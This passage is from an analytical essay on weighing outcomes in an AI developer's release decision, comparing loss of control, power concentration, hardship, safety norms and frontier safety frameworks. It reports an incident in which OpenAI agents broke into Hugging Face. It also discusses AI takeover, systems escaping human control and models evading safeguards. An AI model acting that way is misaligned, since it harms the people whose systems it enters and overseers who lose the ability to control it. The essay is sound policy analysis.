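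But the same respondents valued preventing terrorism deaths and traffic deaths about equally, and hardly any traffic deaths are deliberate. The gap therefore looks as much like a discount for natural disasters as a premium for terrorism. A premium is still possible, because traffic poses a greater personal risk to most people, which could have raised the value they placed on preventing traffic deaths.

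Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, come closer to endorsing a separate measure for deaths from terrorism. They put the best estimates of the value of a statistical life at about $6.5 million on average and suggest that the right figure for terrorism could be twice as high. People may find terrorism more dreadful and uncertain, and less voluntary and controllable, than the workplace risks on which many of the standard estimates are based.

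But an accident involving a poorly understood AI system would also be dreadful, uncertain and beyond its victims' control, even without an attacker. If the argument is right, it supports a higher value for nearly every death in the release decision. At $20 million per death, the developer would still choose vetted access. A premium for dread would also count fear twice if the developer gave public fear its own row.

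Intent matters more for forecasting deaths than for weighting them. Unlike a storm, an attacker who finds one route closed may look for another. Keeney (2007), in *Modeling Values for Anti‐Terrorism Analysis*, recommends also modeling the terrorists' values to suggest what they might do next, and works through the example of plutonium theft and misuse. If attackers are likely to switch weapons, a safeguard against only one weapon saves fewer lives than it seems to, and the analyst should raise the estimate of expected deaths accordingly.

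A developer that still wants to give deliberate deaths extra weight can test whether this changes the ranking. Suppose all the deaths under general release and vetted access come from deliberate attacks, all those under internal use come from accidents, and deliberate deaths count double. The ranking stays the same, though vetted access's lead over general release grows from about $7 billion to $37 billion and its lead over internal use falls from about $116 billion to $86 billion. Since the evidence for extra weight is mixed, the sensible default is to count all deaths equally, then repeat the calculation with deliberate deaths counted double.

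### Losing control to AI systems or to a few people

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside effective human correction and people find it hard or impossible to regain control. Power concentration means that a small group gains control over other people, who cannot check or reverse it. The two could develop in almost the same way, though writers on AI often treat them as separate dangers. In both an AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup, people build AI systems that far outperform them, and those systems seize power. In a takeover, the systems have goals their makers didn't intend and seize power for themselves, whereas in a coup they seize it for a small group that commands them.

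People also fear the two events for nearly the same reasons. Either could lead to killing, which belongs in the deaths row, or to the theft and destruction of property, which belongs with money. The remaining harm is that everyone else permanently loses their say over what happens to them, and that is the same end whoever causes it.

In practice, it may be impossible to tell who is in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe politicians who rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Such a government might look like rule by a few people or by machines. A group could also use AI agents to seize power and then lose control of them. If the developer gave the two dangers separate rows, it would count that disaster twice.

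The best argument for separate rows is that rule by AI systems may be much worse than rule by humans. Human rulers grow old and quarrel, and most care about somebody, while AI systems might have no use for people at all. Much of this difference concerns how long the rule lasts and how many people die under it, and a developer can record both without asking who rules. Some people would also consider rule by AI worse in itself, even if it lasted no longer and killed no more people, and a panel that agreed could give it a higher penalty.

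Forecasters should still estimate the two dangers separately, because each requires different safeguards. Better training might stop an AI system from pursuing power for itself, but it would not stop a chief executive from ordering an obedient system to take over. Forecasters can then allow for the overlap between the two dangers, and the panel can weigh the combined loss once.

### Losing a say without a seizure of power

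Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without anyone taking it from them. Economies and governments now serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. If AI systems did most of this work more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to respond to what people wanted. Competition would also push them to replace people, because those that refused would fall behind their competitors.

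Oil states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens, so it can more easily ignore them while paying off the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to similarly weaken the link between governments and citizens. But oil states still employ human soldiers and officials, so they don't show what would happen if AI did those jobs too.

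Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "absolute" from "relative" disempowerment. In the absolute case, people struggle to obtain food, energy or land because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Many might die, so expected deaths would capture much of the harm. In the relative case, people stay rich or grow richer while their influence shrinks towards nothing. Growth is high, crime is low and public services work well.

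People disagree about how likely these scenarios are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A slowdown might give voters and regulators time to respond. That possibility affects how likely a lasting loss of influence is, but not whether it would be bad.

The ends-and-means test is hard to apply to people's desire for a say in how they are governed. Many people would explain that they want a say because rulers who can ignore them will eventually treat them badly, which makes it a means. A useful test is whether they would give up anything to avoid a permanent ruler who was certain to govern well. People who would are treating a say as an end. The others still have a reason to keep it on the list, as a proxy for how unremovable rulers would treat people a century from now, which nobody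 can estimate. Both groups would give it a row, though probably with different weights.

### A scale for people's say over their future

Besides missing smaller losses, the control row in the release decision suits a sudden coup better than a slow decline that has no clear date. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to track, among them the share of GDP that goes to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These are proxies, and some are loose ones, since laws can become more complex for many reasons. They would work better as evidence for placing a country on a constructed scale, such as this one:

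| Level | People's say 20 years after the release |
|---|---|
| 0 | Voters, courts or rival groups can remove those in power as easily as before, and operators can correct or shut down any widely used AI system. |
| 1 | For more than a month, nobody could correct a small group or AI systems that were running one major institution, such as a ministry or a central bank. Lawful authorities regained control within a year. |
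| 2 | The same happened to a national government, and its people regained control within ten years. |
| 3 | A small group or AI systems govern one country, and its people have no realistic way to regain control. Other countries govern themselves. |
| 4 | The same is true of countries that together hold more than half of the world's population. |
| 5 | The same is true everywhere. |

"Govern" here means making the important decisions. A country whose elections continue but no longer affect those decisions would be at level 3, even if it got there legally. Forecasters would estimate each option's chance of ending at each level, and a panel would decide how bad each level is compared with level 5.

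### Economic disruption

Mass unemployment can kill people, weaken democracy and make families poor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path to a gradual loss of control, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to survive. To the extent that job losses cause deaths or take away people's influence, they are a means, and the first two rows should already include those effects.

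The remaining harm is hardship. Someone who loses a career at 50 may lose a home, a routine and a place in the community without coming near starvation. A total in dollars can hide this, because the money that workers lose may go to other people through lower prices or higher profits. The weights in the release decision put a person-year of unemployment at about $16,700, well below a full-time wage in a rich country. That makes sense only if most of the lost wages go to other people and the unemployment row covers the harm that is left.

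Unemployment is a rough measure of hardship. It counts a former programmer who lives comfortably on investments, but not a translator who keeps working at half the pay. A better measure would be person-years in households whose income, including government support, has fallen by more than a quarter. Analysts could calculate this from income data, but they would still have to work out how much of the loss one model caused. Until then, they can use person-years of unemployment.

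Hardship and influence need separate rows because a remedy for one can make the other worse. A government might reduce hardship by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen a generous income. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes, which would give the state leverage over them. A developer with a single row for "economic disruption" could record the payments as a complete solution and miss the citizens' loss of influence.

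### Safety norms

Safety norms are the practices that AI developers expect of one another, such as testing models before release, reporting incidents promptly and delaying a launch when a test goes badly. A company that skips a test may cause no direct harm but still make it easier for the next company to skip one.

By Keeney's test, norms are plainly a means. Like the safety procedures on the pipeline, they matter because of the accidents they prevent. If the developer could estimate those accidents, it should count them in the rows for deaths and lasting control and leave norms out.

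The harm is hard to estimate because it would come through other companies' decisions about models that don't exist yet. An analyst would have to predict whether competitors will copy the developer, whether regulators will step in, and what the later models will be able to do. Leaving the harm out of the score treats it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. The developer can use a proxy instead, as long as the deaths and control rows exclude harm that arises through other developers' later choices. Otherwise the developer would count that harm twice.

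A second constructed scale could serve as the proxy:

| Level | Practice among leading developers two years after the release |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least two other developers have adopted a stricter practice that the release introduced. |
| 1 | Practice has not changed because of the release. |
| 2 | One other developer has weakened a test or broken a public commitment, and cites the release as a reason. |
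| 3 | At least half of the developers have dropped a test that all of them ran before. |
| 4 | Most developers release models without outside testing, and no regulator objects. |

Outsiders could check most of this after two years, but they could rarely trace a death ten years later to a test that a competitor dropped because of this release.

The row still needs a weight, and choosing one requires a guess about later harm. Suppose a panel thinks a move from level 0 to level 4 would eventually cause between 500 and 5,000 deaths and add between 0.01 and 0.1 of a percentage point to the chance of lasting control. At the exchange rates in the release decision, avoiding that move is worth between $6 billion and $60 billion. If general release led to level 3, vetted access led to level 1, and the levels were evenly spaced, vetted access would gain between $3 billion and $30 billion relative to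 general release. The present gap between the two is less than $7 billion, so the row could matter a great deal.

It could also favour general release. Someone who thinks openness is the norm most worth protecting might expect vetted access to encourage secrecy throughout the industry and lead companies to stop allowing outside tests. If the two levels were reversed, general release would come out ahead by as much as $23 billion. A panel therefore has to agree on which practices prevent harm before it can use the scale.

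Anyone who can give a range of 500 to 5,000 deaths could put those deaths straight into the deaths row, but the argument for a separate row is that this guess is much weaker than the other estimates. A separate row lets readers see what the guess contributes and remove it without changing the others.

Keeney's essay on terrorism takes a similar approach to a legal precedent. The US Justice Department had decided to let authorities monitor conversations between some people in federal custody and their lawyers. Keeney supposes that monitoring would make 20 million people feel freer to go where they please, and that the precedent is as bad as making five million people uneasy about moving around. The gain then outweighs the precedent, but Keeney offers five million only as an illustration, and 50 million would reverse the result. Precedents and safety norms are both hard to quantify because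 most of their effects depend on what other people do later.

### The homeland security precedent

The closest precedent for a list like this is the value model that Keeney and von Winterfeldt published in 2011 for homeland security decisions. The model has objectives ranging from reducing deaths to protecting civil liberties, with a metric for each. It also includes a set of trade-offs and a utility function, a formula that turns the results into one score. Keeney and von Winterfeldt showed how officials could use the model to assess terrorism risk, judge the benefits of countermeasures and build an index of attack severity.

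Civil liberties are a useful comparison for the loss of a say over the future, because a government can restrict them without killing anyone or costing anyone money. The essay on terrorism shows one way to weigh them against deaths. Keeney supposes that monitoring 1,200 prisoners' conversations with their lawyers gives a 10% chance of preventing an attack that would kill 50 people, so it would prevent five expected deaths. If 500 people losing confidential access to a lawyer is as bad as one death, the monitoring does as much harm as 2.4 deaths and is worth it. It is not worth it if a panel thinks that fewer than 240 such losses equal a death.

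An exchange rate of that kind works by counting the people affected and multiplying. This suits a policy that affects 1,200 prisoners better than a change that removes every citizen's ability to reverse any policy. So the precedent supports counting liberty as an outcome, but it helps little with weighing the worst outcomes in the release decision.

The trade-offs were also the least developed part of the homeland security work. CREATE, the research centre where von Winterfeldt led the project, describes it in *Improving Homeland Security with Decision Analysis* as a preliminary exercise that drew on a survey and a literature review. The trade-offs came mainly from the literature, and the researchers left interviews with policymakers for later. They also applied the framework to the global system for detecting smuggled nuclear material and presented "notional" objectives and metrics to the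 officials in charge, which falls well short of a government using the model to make decisions.

In later work for the same department, RAND, a research organisation, kept a broad list of consequences, with six categories: economic damage, deaths and injuries, environmental damage, disruption of critical infrastructure, well-being, and the essential functions of national government. RAND marked some of these as more difficult to value in its presentation. Homeland security analysts have had years to work on this problem and a record of attacks to learn from, so AI developers should expect at least as much trouble setting their own exchange rates between outcomes.

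### A short list

For the release decision, the ends-and-means test reduces the five candidates to three ends. Money is a fourth, and safety norms stay on as a proxy:

| Objective | Attribute | What goes in the row |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths and serious injuries | Expected deaths, plus a fraction of a death for each serious injury | Harm from misuse, accidents, AI systems outside human control and violent rulers |
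| People keep a say over their future | Six-level scale | Loss of control and power concentration, whether sudden or gradual |
| Less hardship | Person-years in households with a large loss of income | Economic disruption, apart from the deaths and loss of influence it causes |
| More benefits and less financial damage | Dollars | Delayed products and research, theft, damage to property |
| Safety norms (proxy) | Five-level scale | Only harm that comes through other developers' later choices |

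The list can suggest new options even before anyone scores it. Keeney recommends asking what would improve each objective, because a decision maker can't choose an option that nobody has thought of. Asking this about people's say over their future might lead the developer to let outside inspectors watch how its staff use the model. If that cut the chance of lasting control under vetted access from 0.4% to 0.3%, it would be worth $10 billion, which is more than vetted access's present lead over general release. A developer that looked only at deaths and forgone benefits would have had no reason to consider inspections.

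### What constructed scales conceal

The main objection to the list is that constructed scales make contested judgements look like measurements. Somebody chose to put one country and half the world at different levels, and somebody else had to decide how far apart those levels are, yet "Level 3" sounds like a reading from an instrument.

That spacing can determine the decision. Suppose forecasters add a 1% chance of level 3 under general release and a 3% chance under vetted access, because they think a few privileged users could capture a government more easily if nobody else had the model. The chances of level 5 stay at 0.2% and 0.4%. If the panel treats level 3 as a hundredth as bad as level 5, vetted access is better by about $4.7 billion. If it treats level 3 as a twentieth as bad, general release is better by about $3.3 billion. Internal use remains last in both cases. Two panels could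 agree on every forecast and on the weight of every row, and still choose different options because they disagreed about how bad it is for one country to lose self-government permanently, compared with the whole world losing it.

Supporters of the longer list can point out that counting deaths also involves a hidden judgement about how much each death matters, as does counting years of life lost. Keeney's book compares the deaths of a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old, which a count of deaths treats as equal. The child could have expected to live another 66 years and the older person another 6, so counting lost years gives the child's death eleven times the weight.

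But a critic who prefers to count years of life lost can take the death records, look up the ages and recalculate. Constructed scales allow only part of this recalculation. If the developer publishes the chance of each level under each option, critics can substitute their own view of how bad each level is, but they can't recover distinctions the scale leaves out. On the scale above, the permanent loss of self-government is at level 3 whether it happens in a country of one million people or 300 million.

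## The view that each source of risk should be judged separately

AI developers mostly avoid comparing how bad different kinds of loss are. Their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks, set a separate limit for each source of risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that escape human control. A model that reaches one limit needs stronger safeguards, even if it is far below the others. Developers therefore don't have to decide how much biological risk equals a given amount of cyber risk.

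### How developers divide the risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on itself). In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical. The company was still applying these thresholds in September 2026.

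The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. The first concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and the second concerns new ones. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth concerns AI that automates research, with a focus for now on AI research.

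The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the code and a Californian law, uses the same four.

| Source of risk | OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI's framework for the EU and California | Anthropic's policy |
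|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Three tiers | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Listed, without tiers of their own | No threshold |
| Cyberattack | Two thresholds | Three tiers | No threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds | Part of loss of control | One threshold |
| AI systems acting against human control | Under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | One threshold |
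| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Listed, without tiers | No threshold |

### Categories that developers have added or dropped

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its own list by separating self-improvement from a broader category called "model autonomy". It did so because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo, and because self-improvement needs different tests. OpenAI moved two other parts of the old category, acting alone over long periods and surviving or copying itself without permission, to research because it thought its account of how they cause harm was too immature for formal limits. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to research. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, and the company can't study these risks fully without access to classified information.

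OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, explaining that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to respond but denies that this relieves OpenAI of its own responsibility. In the first version of the framework, a model reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. A model with that ability seems just as alarming even if society also has to respond.

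The subject has since returned as "harmful manipulation" in the framework for the EU and California, where it includes influence campaigns and election interference. But OpenAI has written no tiers for it, so no test result would currently put a model over a limit. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

Anthropic has narrowed its list too. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) describes the February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite but doesn't discuss the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons.

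### Why separate limits make sense

A test for one danger reveals little about another. To assess biological risk, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and whether it can use tools to order materials. To assess cyber risk, it tests whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. These results can't be put in a common unit until someone forecasts the harm that each capability would cause, and that forecast is usually the weakest part of the analysis.

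The required protections also differ. For models that reach the High level in biology, OpenAI requires strong security and protection against misuse. In cybersecurity, it also requires protection against the model itself when employees use it on a large scale inside the company. In self-improvement, it requires only strong security. A developer could use a single risk score to judge that a model was too dangerous, but not to decide which of these protections to build.

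Companies can also make different experts responsible for different sources of risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, says that OpenAI has separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement. OpenAI denies a *Financial Times* report that it disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin complains that no single team now looks at all the risks together. OpenAI answers that all three leaders report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. She can therefore oversee every source, but she would still need a method for comparing them.

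OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best recent example of a separate limit being applied. By August 2026, early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, keeping its largest planned run on hold, and starting to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, confirms that the model had reached the Critical level. Under the framework, a reassuring result in biology could not have cancelled the extra cyber safeguards, and OpenAI could act without estimating how many people Astra might kill.

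But safeguards are becoming harder to divide by source of risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges them by stage, with isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misbehaving models after release. An isolated environment can contain a model whether the worry is hacking or loss of control. OpenAI had already said in August that it needed a broader approach than its present framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such an argument could cover several sources of risk together, but OpenAI says it is still working towards a full version.

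### A good result in one row and a bad one in another

Separate limits also stop a developer from using progress against one danger to excuse another. For example, suppose the expected deaths from a release come from three sources. The frameworks set limits on capabilities, but this example uses limits on deaths because the arithmetic is easier to follow.

| Expected deaths from | A: general release | B: vetted users first | C: internal use only | Limit |
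|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 4,000 | 1,500 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,500 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| AI systems outside human control | 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **6,000** | **3,000** | **2,000** | none |

Only vetted access stays within all three limits. Internal use has the lowest total deaths, but it exceeds the limit for AI systems outside human control because it triples the deaths from them. General release exceeds the limits for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

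If the numbers are right, rejecting internal use looks perverse, because internal use would save 1,000 more lives than vetted access. The best defence of rejecting it is that some of the numbers are probably wrong. Suppose the developer has underestimated how easily thieves could steal the model, and the true figure for biological weapons under internal use is 2,000 instead of 200. The total would then rise to 3,800, making internal use worse than vetted access. With separate limits, the developer can't use an optimistic guess about biology to justify accepting a control problem it already knows it has.

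This defence is strongest when estimates are poor and developers have a reason to skew them. It would be much weaker if the estimates became reliable.

### Counting the same harm twice

A source of risk is a cause of harm, and a death belongs in the same outcome category whatever caused it. Ziosi and colleagues treat identifying sources and identifying consequences as separate tasks, as established risk-management standards do. Developers need to do both, and listing sources completes only the first.

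Sources of risk also overlap. The break-in at Hugging Face was both a cyberattack and a case of AI systems acting outside their developer's control. OpenAI warns that a model that has strong hacking skills and can act alone for long periods might get past safeguards and undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Anthropic expects automated AI research to make the other dangers on its list develop very quickly. One disaster could therefore begin with self-improvement, continue as a cyberattack and end in a loss of control.

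This overlap does little harm if a developer uses limits, because the model has to pass two sets of checks and one may catch a danger that the other misses. It is a serious error if the developer instead turns the sources into attributes and gives them weights.

The release decision shows how large that error can be. Safety norms, like sources of risk, matter only through their effect on harm. Suppose the figures for deaths and lasting control already include the effect of weaker norms, but a panel adds "safety norms" as a fifth attribute with a weight of 0.2. It multiplies the other four weights by 0.8 so that all five sum to 1. On the new attribute, it scores general release at 0, vetted access at 0.5 and internal use at 1.

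| | A: general release | B: vetted users first | C: internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original total | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.3575 |
| Original total × 0.8 | 0.548 | 0.564 | 0.286 |
| Safety norms × 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **New total** | **0.548** | **0.664** | **0.486** |

Vetted access's lead over general release grows from 0.02 to 0.116, although nobody has forecast a new consequence. At the new weights, the extra 0.1 for vetted access counts as much as preventing about 4,200 expected deaths. The 6,000 expected deaths under general release already include any that weaker norms would cause, so the panel has counted those deaths twice.

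Internal use gains even more, moving from 0.3275 behind general release to only 0.062 behind. If the panel gave safety norms a weight of 0.25, internal use would overtake general release, and with a weight above about 0.41 it would rank first. A panel that wanted a particular answer could get it by adding enough attributes on which its preferred option scores well.

To check for this mistake, the panel can ask whether the forecasters would raise their estimate of deaths if safety norms got worse. If they would, the deaths row already includes at least part of the harm.

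### Harms that belong to no listed source

A list of risk sources can also leave out some consequences entirely. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it passes five tests. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, it must be measurable, and the harm must be severe enough. The danger must also be new, meaning that people could not already cause it with older tools, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

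These tests are sensible for deciding what a laboratory can measure before a release, but much less suitable for deciding what matters. Mass unemployment builds up over years, and governments can soften it, so it would probably fail the last test. A gradual loss of people's say over their future might be impossible to reverse, but no evaluation of a single model could measure it well.

Power concentration doesn't fit any of the categories. If a company's leaders used an obedient model to take over a country, the model would not be out of control, and they might not need a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic comes closest to covering this. Its threshold for automated research mentions sudden changes in the global balance of power, and it recommends controls that would bind even a company's chief executive. But these controls are among its industry-wide recommendations, which it says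 it can't commit to following alone.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds the same weakness more widely. Most of the 12 companies it covers score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories the companies have already chosen. Signing the EU code should help. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has made available one developer's framework that uses the code's four categories and adds a step for finding other systemic risks, including large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society. This is better than a closed list, provided someone is responsible for acting on the findings.

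### Starting from the outcome

Meta took a different approach, which it called "outcomes-led", in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. The company first chose catastrophic outcomes to prevent, then worked out how someone might cause them, and then asked whether a model would make any of those ways possible. The outcomes included widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, and the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill.

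Working backward from an outcome can reveal causes that a list of sources would miss. A developer that started with "people permanently lose their say over how they live" would find that AI takeover could cause it, but so could a coup by the developer's own executives or a slow, unplanned dependence on AI systems.

Meta grouped its outcomes under cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, which left out loss of control and power concentration. Several of the outcomes were also means to further harm. The takeover of a well-protected company network, for example, matters because of what the attackers steal or shut down afterward. In practice the two approaches are closer than their names suggest, since OpenAI also asks for a causal path to severe harm and acknowledges that Meta's framework helped inform its five tests.

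### When every option passes, or none does

Supporters of separate limits can fairly reply that the double-counting calculation is an argument against weighting sources, which they don't do. If a developer adds a limit for safety norms, its limit on cyber risk stays the same. Setting a limit still takes judgement, but a panel can decide how much biological risk is too much without comparing it with unemployment or delayed medicine.

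But separate limits, like a single limit on total deaths, don't rank the options that meet them. In the example above, only one option did. If the developer raised the limits to 4,000 deaths from biological weapons and 1,500 from each of the other sources, all three options would meet them, and the limits would give no reason to prefer 2,000 total deaths to 6,000. If it lowered them to 1,000, 500 and 400, all three would fail.

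Internal use fails only one of the stricter limits, while the other options fail all three. But picking it for that reason would bring back weights that nobody chose, because counting failures gives every limit equal weight and treats a narrow miss like a huge one.

When every option fails, a developer can wait until it has better safeguards, and often it should. Waiting is less attractive when competitors carry on. Anthropic used to commit to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that commitment in 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first find that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change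 and remain more protective than the competitor. Both companies have to compare the harm from their own model with the harm from standing aside, and they can't do that with a list of separate limits.

Anthropic now requires regular reports that assess each threat, then the overall risk, and then whether the benefits justify that risk. Its policy doesn't set rates for trading one outcome against another in the last two steps, so the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy have to use their judgement. A developer could make that judgement easier to inspect by first excluding options that exceed limits on each source of risk, then scoring the rest by their consequences. It would choose vetted access without needing a score under the original limits, but would still have to weigh deaths, control, hardship and money under the looser ones.

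## The view that some losses should not be traded

A developer that removes options that are too risky and then scores the rest still lets gains in one outcome make up for losses in another. It would accept a higher chance that a small group takes lasting control if the option also produced enough new medicine. Some people think no amount of medicine could justify that added risk. They may object because the loss could never be undone, or because it would violate rights that nobody may trade away on other people's behalf.

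### Priority for permanent loss

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Under maxipok, a rule of thumb he proposed in 2002 and repeated in a 2013 paper, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. People could survive such a catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the examples of a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime and an AI that takes over but keeps some humans alive.

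The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Precipice* (2020) of mistakes "from which we could never recover". Survivors of an ordinary disaster can rebuild and learn from it, but an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. In the chapter *Existential risk*, Ord gives several reasons for concern, some of which don't depend on counting lives. Humanity would lose everything it might have become, and future generations would lose their chance to live well. A generation that let this happen would also betray the earlier ones that built what it inherited. Ord adds that a civilisation can have virtues and vices, as a person can, and that humanity may have cosmic significance.

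These are good reasons to give permanent loss great weight. They don't show that even the smallest reduction in its chance is worth more than any other gain, which maxipok implies if taken literally.

### Strict priority in the release decision

Strict priority works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) sets out the rule for two options. The decision maker picks the one with the lower probability of catastrophe, and compares their other costs and benefits only if the probabilities are equal.

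If the developer gives strict priority to preventing lasting control, it chooses general release, which has the lowest chance of the three, at 0.2%. General release also has the most expected deaths and the most unemployment, but the developer would compare those rows only to break a tie. Adding extinction to the list of catastrophes would not change the choice. Even if all 6,000 expected deaths came from a small chance of killing all eight billion people alive, that chance would be less than 0.0001%, far smaller than the gap of 0.2 percentage points in the control row.

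A much smaller gap would have the same effect. Suppose forecasters put the chance of lasting control at 0.399999% for general release and 0.4% for vetted access. The decision would then depend on a difference of one in 100 million, which nobody can measure. General release would still win, despite 3,000 more expected deaths. If a new forecast then moved general release to 0.400001%, vetted access would win.

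The rule's defenders, whom Stefánsson discusses, recommend it partly because, when nobody can specify the probabilities precisely, a simple rule that puts catastrophe first may produce better decisions than a formula full of invented numbers. The developer would need to know only which option has the lowest chance of lasting control. That is an advantage when everyone agrees on how the options rank, but here they might not. Someone who expects careless users to let dangerous AI systems loose could rank general release last.

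### The continuity condition

Strict priority also conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. One of the theory's conditions, called continuity, concerns any three outcomes where a person prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*. There must be some probability *p*, above 0 and below 1, that makes the person indifferent between *y* for certain and a gamble on the other two:

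*y* ~ [*x* with probability *p*, *z* with probability 1 − *p*]

Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, considers a wonderful society in which one person could live a happy minute longer, but only at some risk of existential catastrophe. Continuity implies that the extra minute is worth the risk if the risk is small enough. Maxipok forbids the gamble at any odds, because any chance of catastrophe lowers the probability of an OK outcome.

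People sometimes risk their own lives for small gains. Someone who drops a £5 note might go back across the street for it, despite a slight chance that a car will kill them. That doesn't prove it would be irrational to refuse such a risk, especially when the catastrophe would happen to everyone.

A more troubling objection to strict priority proceeds by small steps. It starts with a ranking of all possible societies from worst to best, with only a slight difference between neighbours. Most people would accept some gamble between the society just above their own and the one just below. If a person always accepts a slightly worse losing outcome in exchange for a high enough chance of winning, still short of certainty, then repeating the exchange eventually makes the losing outcome the catastrophe. The person has then agreed to risk catastrophe for a slight gain. To block this, a supporter of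 strict priority has to find a step where the losing outcome gets only slightly worse, yet no chance of winning short of certainty can make up for it.

### Drawing the line

Extinction may provide such a step, since a species either dies out or it doesn't, but most other catastrophes come in degrees. In an example from Stefánsson's 2024 paper, a government's health advisers agree that avoiding a lockdown would put at most *x* − 1 extra patients in intensive care, and the government accepts this for the sake of the economy. Then the least reliable expert predicts *x* patients, the number that the government has defined as catastrophic. Because he might be right, no economic gain, however large, can now justify avoiding a lockdown, even though his prediction is only one patient higher than the number the government had accepted.

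Lasting control also comes in degrees, because a regime can last for 20 years or 1,000. If a panel draws a sharp line at 100 years, a single day can matter more than any number of deaths. If it leaves the line vague, its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three plans lead to dictatorships of 20, 60 and 100 years, and the longer ones bring more medical progress. The panel is sure that 20 years is not a catastrophe and that 100 years is, but it can't decide about 60. If it applies strict priority only when it is sure, the medical benefits lead it to prefer 60 years to 20 and 100 years to 60, but it prefers 20 years to 100 to avoid the catastrophe. Each plan loses one of these comparisons, so if the panel forbids every plan that loses one, it forbids all three.

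### A large but finite weight

A developer can avoid these problems and still take permanent loss very seriously by giving it a large but finite weight. In the release decision, a certainty of lasting control counts the same as one million deaths. If the developer raised that figure above about 1.33 million and kept the other exchange rates, general release would score better than vetted access. The developer would then make the same choice as under strict priority, but the size of the gap in risk between the two options would matter.

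Suppose the developer considers lasting control as bad as the death of all eight billion people alive. If vetted access raises the chance of lasting control by one in 100 million, the extra risk counts for only 80 deaths, and vetted access is easily the better option. This protection against deciding by tiny differences in risk disappears if the weight is large enough. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could set it at a quadrillion deaths. The same difference would then count for ten million deaths, and the developer would again be deciding by differences nobody can measure.

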